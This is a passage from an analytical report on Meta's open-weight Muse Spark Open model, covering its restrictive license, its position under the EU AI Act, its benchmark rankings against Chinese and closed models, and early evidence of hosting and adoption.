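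The third case is a company that brings in $1 billion a year and rents out the model through an API. Either its revenue or its API business alone would require an agreement with Meta. Meta names Together AI, Fireworks, Baseten, Modal and OpenRouter as "hosted inference partners", which suggests that it already had arrangements with them, though it disclosed no terms.

On October 16, the day after the release, ModelIndex.ai's *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed five hosts: Baseten, Fireworks, Modal, Nebius and Together. All five charged $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens, the same as Meta charges for its closed Muse Spark models. Hosts of open models normally try to undercut one another. These five may have agreed on prices with Meta, or they may have simply copied Meta's price on the first day and left competition for later.

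### Compared with Llama and Apache 2.0

Muse Glimmer uses Apache 2.0, so Meta released its two open-weight models of 2026 on very different terms.

| | Apache 2.0 | Llama licenses | Muse Model License |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs separate permission | Nobody | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users when the version came out | Larger companies that sell hosted access, and possibly others |
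| Label | None, apart from legal notices | "Built with Llama" | "Built with Muse Spark Open" or "Built with Muse" |
| Acceptable use policy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training other models on outputs | Unrestricted | Banned at first; allowed since Llama 3.1 if the new model's name begins with "Llama" | Unclear, because the license's terms extend to outputs |
| Regional exclusion | None | Multimodal Llama 4 models, for people and companies based in the EU | None in either account |

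Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* already lets developers put a "Built with Llama" label on a website, in a product's interface or documentation, on an "about" page or in a blog post.

Meta withheld rights to Llama 4's multimodal models from individuals living in the European Union and companies with their main place of business there, although they could still use products that others had built with the models. Muse Spark Open is also multimodal, but neither Riley nor Lambert mentions a similar exclusion. One of the launch hosts, Nebius, is Dutch, which also suggests that Meta dropped the rule.

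Llama's license required companies with more than 700 million users to get Meta's permission. That affected a handful of giant consumer companies and left hosting companies free to sell access to the models. If Riley is right, the Muse license would let a social network build the model into its app without permission or a fee, while a much smaller hosting company would need Meta's agreement. Meta was not selling access to its models when it wrote the Llama licenses, but it is now, so hosting companies have become its competitors.

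### Is it an open-source license?

The Muse license doesn't meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI because it restricts use. It forbids whole fields of activity and requires some hosts to ask Meta for permission first. These restrictions also break the older rules for software licenses. Lambert thinks the acceptable use policy alone makes the model "extremely not open-source".

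The license does better on the freedoms to study, modify and share. People may modify the model and share their versions, but Meta's conditions still apply to those versions. They may study the weights freely, but they can learn less because Meta is withholding the training data. The label requirement would probably not disqualify the license by itself, because open-source licenses can also require credit.

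In the announcement, Meta accurately calls Muse Spark Open an "open-weight" model, which is at least a more careful label than the one it used for Llama.

### The exemption in the EU AI Act

The difference between open-weight and open-source models can have legal consequences in the EU. Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for the European AI Office, which enforces these rules, and information for companies that build on their models. It exempts models released under a free and open-source license if the developer also publishes their weights and information about their architecture and use.

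The exemption makes sense if outsiders can already inspect the model and use it as they wish. Even then, the developer still needs a copyright policy and has to publish a summary of the training data. The summary doesn't have to reveal much. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the closed Muse Spark, for example, gives the amount of each kind of data only as a range.

Publishing a model's weights is only one condition of the exemption, so a restrictive license can still disqualify the model. Under the Act, a free and open-source license lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model. Meta's license allows much of this, but it forbids some uses and requires certain companies to get a separate agreement. A regulator could reasonably conclude that the model is not free in the sense the Act requires. Muse Glimmer has a much stronger claim to the exemption because its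 license, Apache 2.0, has neither restriction.

The license may not matter for Muse Spark Open. Constantin (2026) explains in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* that the Act's exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which must meet every obligation whatever their license. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. An open license does not reduce this harm, and open weights can make it harder to contain. Developers must therefore also evaluate these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

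The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate is six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. Muse Spark Open has 42 billion active parameters, so it would cross the line after about 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (42 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁵

Meta has not said how much text it used. It trained Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024, so 40 trillion would be a large but plausible increase. The reinforcement learning after that training adds to the total. By the same formula, the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the limit. The European Commission can also place a model in the class for other reasons, such as its abilities.

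Constantin argues that the exemption is designed for companies that, like Meta, open a weaker model and keep their strongest one closed. That is true in general, but Muse Spark Open probably doesn't benefit. It would have to stay out of the systemic-risk class and have a license that regulators accept as free and open-source, and it could easily fail to meet both requirements.

Constantin reports that the Commission can fine a company 3% of its global turnover. For Meta, that would be about $7 billion at the pace of its revenue in the first half of 2026. Meta refused to sign the code of practice that explains how companies can meet these duties, so it has to show that it complies in some other way.

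### Do custom terms put developers off?

Lambert thinks that if anything holds Muse Spark Open back, it will be the license. He objects that the terms are complicated, differ from the standard ones developers know, and have never been tested in court. A company's lawyers already know Apache 2.0, but with Muse Spark Open they have to work out what counts as hosting, whether the company's customers are critical infrastructure, and how the terms apply to a model trained on its outputs.

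He also concedes that licenses have not so far determined which models people adopt. He expects many developers to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. He says almost nobody adds the "Built with" labels that Meta and Moonshot AI ask for.

If he is right, the license mainly burdens careful companies. A two-person start-up can ignore it and probably never hear from Meta, but a bank can't ignore it, and neither can a start-up that hopes to be bought, because the buyer's lawyers will ask about the models in its products. These careful companies are also the most likely to pay for support, hosting and custom versions. Lambert calls the custom terms an unnecessary strategic risk for a company trying to win developers back. That seems right for the label and the rule on outputs, which bring Meta little benefit.

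### Should large hosts share their revenue?

The hosting rule is easier to defend. Without it, a host that paid nothing toward training could undercut Meta with Meta's own model. That would give a developer good reason to keep its next model closed. If hosts pay a share, the developer can earn something from an open release, and people who run the model themselves still get it free.

Customers who rent the model from a hosting company bear the cost of Meta's fee. If Meta took 20% of a host's sales (the real terms are secret), a host that spends $3 on computing per million output tokens would have to charge $3.75 to break even. Meta pays no such fee on its own API, so a host's costs would have to be 20% lower than Meta's to match its break-even price.

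Renters would therefore lose some of the price competition that makes open weights attractive, but they would keep other benefits, such as the freedom to change hosts or move the model to their own machines. That is a fair exchange for a model this expensive to train, provided Meta does not use the agreements to set the hosts' prices. Meta could collect the same share with a short hosting clause and drop the conditions on labels and outputs that make the license hard for everyone else to use.

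## Meta's open models against their rivals, October to December

Wang had argued that developers needed an open American model. In October 2026, Meta released the strongest one by a wide margin, but at least five Chinese models that anyone could download were stronger. There is little public evidence of how many people use Meta's model.

### Where Muse Spark Open ranks

The day after Meta's release, the Chinese technology site 智东西 reported open-weight models' rankings on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in *刚刚，美国最强开源模型发布！放中国只能排第七？* (2026). Muse Spark Open scored 39, and the article's title suggests the model would rank only seventh in China.

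| Model | Developer | Score, October 15–17 |
|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi, China | 46 |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu AI, China | 45 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI, China | 44 |
| Ling-3.1-flash | Ant Group, China | 41 |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta, United States | 39 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek, China | 39 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | 38 (weights not yet out) |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Nvidia, United States | 26 |

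*Muse Spark Open vs GLM 5.3 vs Kimi K3* (Aleinikov, 2026) reports Kimi K3's score, and Lambert reports Mistral's. A fifth Chinese model, Step 5 Preview, also ranked above Meta's.

These scores are almost certainly from version 4.3 of the index, which Artificial Analysis replaced at the end of October. Muse Spark 1.2 scored above 50 in August, but that was on an earlier version whose scores are not comparable with these, so the lower score is not a sign that safety training ruined the model.

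Meta's lead over other American developers was large. On the same day that Meta released Muse Spark Open, Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which Artificial Analysis (2026) called the leading American open-weight model, with a score of 26. Nvidia could have held that title for a few hours at most. The ranking implies that OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma and Meta's own Muse Glimmer scored no more than 26 on this version of the index.

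Two other Western companies were close to releasing strong open models. Reflection, an American start-up, had announced its first model, Beam, and Mistral had announced Mistral Large 4. Lambert observes that Meta published the weights of a smarter model before either company released its own. Mistral was only one point behind, so Meta's lead among Western developers was much less secure than its lead among American ones.

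Muse Spark Open also costs less to use than the Chinese models it trails. Aleinikov reports an average of $0.84 per task on the index, compared with about $2 for GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. A company running 10,000 such tasks would save more than $11,000. The saving is attractive for routine work that all three models can do, but it disappears quickly if an engineer has to spend an hour fixing the cheaper model's mistakes.

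Muse Spark Open is also easier to host. It runs on two Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Moonshot's latest model, a further-trained version of Kimi K3, has three trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026) in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. At four bits each, the parameters take up 1,500 gigabytes. Three of the same Mac Studios could hold them, but with almost no memory left for anything else.

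Muse Glimmer competes with much smaller models. In August, Artificial Analysis gave it 35 on the version of the index then in use, three points behind both Alibaba's Qwen3.6 27B and Ant's Ling 3.0 Flash. That agrees with Meta's own figures, in which Qwen was Glimmer's strongest rival. Glimmer beat Llama 4 Maverick by 21 points with less than a tenth as many parameters. By mid-October, Alibaba had a newer model, Qwen3.8 27B, which Artificial Analysis was using to time laptops.

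### Did Meta halve the gap with China?

Lambert estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese open models roughly halved that week. Without Muse Spark Open and Beam, he writes, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. He says that for people who need top performance, the leading American open models went from "largely irrelevant" to "behind but relevant".

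The index supports a somewhat larger estimate. Before Meta's release, the best American open-weight model trailed the best Chinese one by 20 points (46 to 26). Afterward, the gap was seven points, about a third as large. The progress looks less impressive when measured in time, because Meta's model still scored five points lower than Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released three months earlier, on July 16.

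Lambert also wondered why Moonshot and Zhipu AI had been so quiet since the summer. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, six days after his article. The model scores 55 on version 4.3.2 of the index, 11 points above Kimi K3 and 16 above Muse Spark Open, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

Moonshot did not publish the weights immediately but promised them by November 4, according to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026), dated December 4, describes the model as open-weight, which suggests that Moonshot kept its promise. If it did, the gap had grown back to 16 points, most of the way to the original 20, within three weeks of Meta's release.

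Lambert was right about the week he was describing, but the improvement could last only if Chinese companies didn't release better models. Meta adapted Muse Spark Open from a model it had launched in August and released it more than two months later. Open models released after that long a delay will usually be competing with newer ones.

### The gap to the closed models

Willison's post on Kimi K3.1 Pro also gives scores for the best closed models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. Muse Spark Open was therefore 19 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and 14 behind the other three.

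Meta's own closed model, Muse Wonder, was probably also about 14 points ahead. Franzen reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro passed it on the index, so Wonder scored 55 or lower. Lambert considers Wonder similar to GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which would put it at around 53.

On October 27, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index, and the open models fell back sharply.

| Model | Version 4.3 | Version 5 |
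|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 58 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 53 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (closed) | 53 | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 55 | 46 |
| GLM-5.3 | 45 | 32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 39 | 32 (updated model) |
| Muse Spark Open | 39 | 32 or lower |

The version 5 scores for GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek come from *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026). The last entry is inferred from Artificial Analysis naming those two as the leaders among models whose weights were already out. Muse Spark Open therefore cannot have scored higher than them, and was at least 26 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Both leaders scored below Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, which scored 36.

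Artificial Analysis reported that the gap between the best closed model and the best open one, counting Kimi K3.1 Pro, had grown from 3 points to 12. The gap grew because the company had changed the tests, and 60% of the index now relied on questions or answers that developers could not see in advance. If open models had done well partly because their developers trained them on material resembling the public tests, private tests would lower their scores.

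However, the company also gave more weight to long scientific and programming tasks, and open models may be worse at those. Because both changes came at once, the new scores don't show which explanation is right. One result suggests that developers training for the test is not the whole explanation. The updated DeepSeek model scored 28% on FrontierCode 2.0, a private benchmark that measures whether the maintainers of real software projects would accept a model's changes. That was slightly better than Gemini 4 Argon's 25.7%.

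In December, EconoTimes still reported a gap of 11 to 12 points for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The figure matches the October scores, so it may not account for closed models released since then.

Kimi K3.1 Pro also weakens one argument for keeping Muse Wonder closed, because Meta would give away less of an advantage by opening Wonder than it would have in early October. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Wonder on version 4.3, and Moonshot charges half as much for it, at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Because the weights are available, customers can also run it without Moonshot.

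The safety of releasing Wonder openly depends partly on whether Meta still ignores competitors' releases when it judges risk, as it did in April.

### Would developers choose an American model?

Developers don't always choose the highest-scoring model. Lambert writes that Western open-weight models get "astonishingly more adoption" than Chinese models of the same size and performance, even though the Chinese ones usually come out first.

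Chinese laboratories made seven of the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face in late 2025. This is consistent with Lambert's comparison, because Chinese companies released many more strong models and so could lead in total downloads even if a similar Western model was usually more popular. Lambert's comparison is more relevant to Meta because it covers what happens when a Western company offers a comparable model.

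He does not attribute the preference to a single cause. One likely cause is that banks, governments and large companies worry about relying on Chinese technology, as Wang expected. Another may be that many engineers already know how to work with models from Meta, Google and OpenAI.

Demand for open models was also growing. Lambert dates the growth to GLM-5.2, an earlier Zhipu AI model that he considers the first open one capable enough for open-ended agents. Since then, he reports, hosting companies have expanded quickly and many businesses now want to own the models they depend on. Muse Spark Open performs better than GLM-5.2, so he thinks it should be good enough for those customers, and he sees few obstacles to its adoption apart from the license.

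Someone who follows the market closely made that forecast two days after the release. Testing it requires knowing how much people use the model, and the usual measures of use don't work equally well for Meta's two open models.

| Measure | What it is good for | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Muse Glimmer, which people run on their own computers | Automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly, while a host can serve thousands of customers from one download |
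| Modified versions | Interest among people who adapt models | Anyone can post a version that nobody uses, and companies often keep theirs private |
| Hosted traffic | Muse Spark Open, which most developers will rent | It misses private use, and a few large customers can dominate it |
| Named users | Whether businesses trust the model with real work | A company may announce a trial and later drop the model |

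A low download count would therefore be bad news for Glimmer but would mean little for Muse Spark Open, which is too big to run on most people's computers. Comparing Muse Spark Open's downloads with Llama's large totals would also be unfair, because the most popular Llama models were small.

### What is known about use

Most of the evidence so far is about availability. Seven services offered Muse Spark Open on its first day. Hosting a model this large ties up expensive chips, so these companies must have expected customers, but Meta had arranged at least some of the partnerships before the launch.

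*Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* recorded how reliably five of the hosts were running the model on October 16. Baseten and Modal had no interruptions. Together's service was up 93.9% of the time, Nebius's 87.4% and Fireworks' 86.1%. Heavy demand or ordinary trouble with a new and very large model could explain the failures.

The first modified versions are even less informative. Unsloth, whose Hugging Face account has about 37,700 followers, had seven likes on its compressed copy soon after the release, which was too early to tell much about how popular the copy became.

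By November, Muse Spark Open was at least a model that customers might want to compare across hosts. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), published on November 9, covers six open-weight models, four of them Chinese. The other two are Muse Spark Open and gpt-oss-120b. gpt-oss-120b was then 15 months old and far behind the Chinese models, so its inclusion weakly supports Lambert's view that American models attract more users than their scores would suggest.

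The index exists because two hosts can sell the same open model and deliver different quality. A host may compress the weights to save money, limit the length of answers, or introduce a bug in its software. On October 16, for example, Baseten and Nebius were serving Muse Spark Open at about four bits per parameter, a quarter of the precision of Meta's release. Artificial Analysis runs its own copy of each model and compares the hosts' answers with that copy's on tests of tool use, scientific reasoning and recall from long documents.

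Of the 103 hosted services it tested across the six models, 24 were measurably less accurate than its own copy. With 95% confidence intervals, chance alone would account for only two or three. A developer renting an open model therefore has to choose the host as carefully as the model. Muse Wonder customers don't have to choose a host, because they can rent the model only from Meta.

### What Meta might open next

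Wang explained Meta's policy to Reuters on the day the company released Muse Spark Open. According to ifeng's *Meta称Muse Spark Open为美国最强开源模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, he said Meta would generally not open its most powerful models, for safety and capability reasons, but intended to keep releasing good ones. He expected most of the world's AI to run on open models and said those models should come from the United States.

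In April, Axios had paraphrased Wang as holding a similar view. Here he made the case himself and also predicted that open models would become the usual choice. If he is right, the best open model matters more than the best closed one, so it is awkward for his argument that Chinese companies still led in open models.

His policy keeps Muse Wonder closed for as long as it is among Meta's strongest models. It gives Meta more freedom to open Muse Spark 1.3, which Wonder overtook in October. Opening 1.3 would reveal little about the design of Meta's models, since it shares a base with the version people can already download, but Meta still sells access to 1.3.

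Meta released an open version of Muse Spark 1.2 about ten weeks after launching the model. On the same schedule, an open Muse Spark 1.3 would have come out in mid-November. But Artificial Analysis lists that model's weights as "Not available", and in early December Muse Spark Open still appeared to be Meta's most recent open-weight language model.
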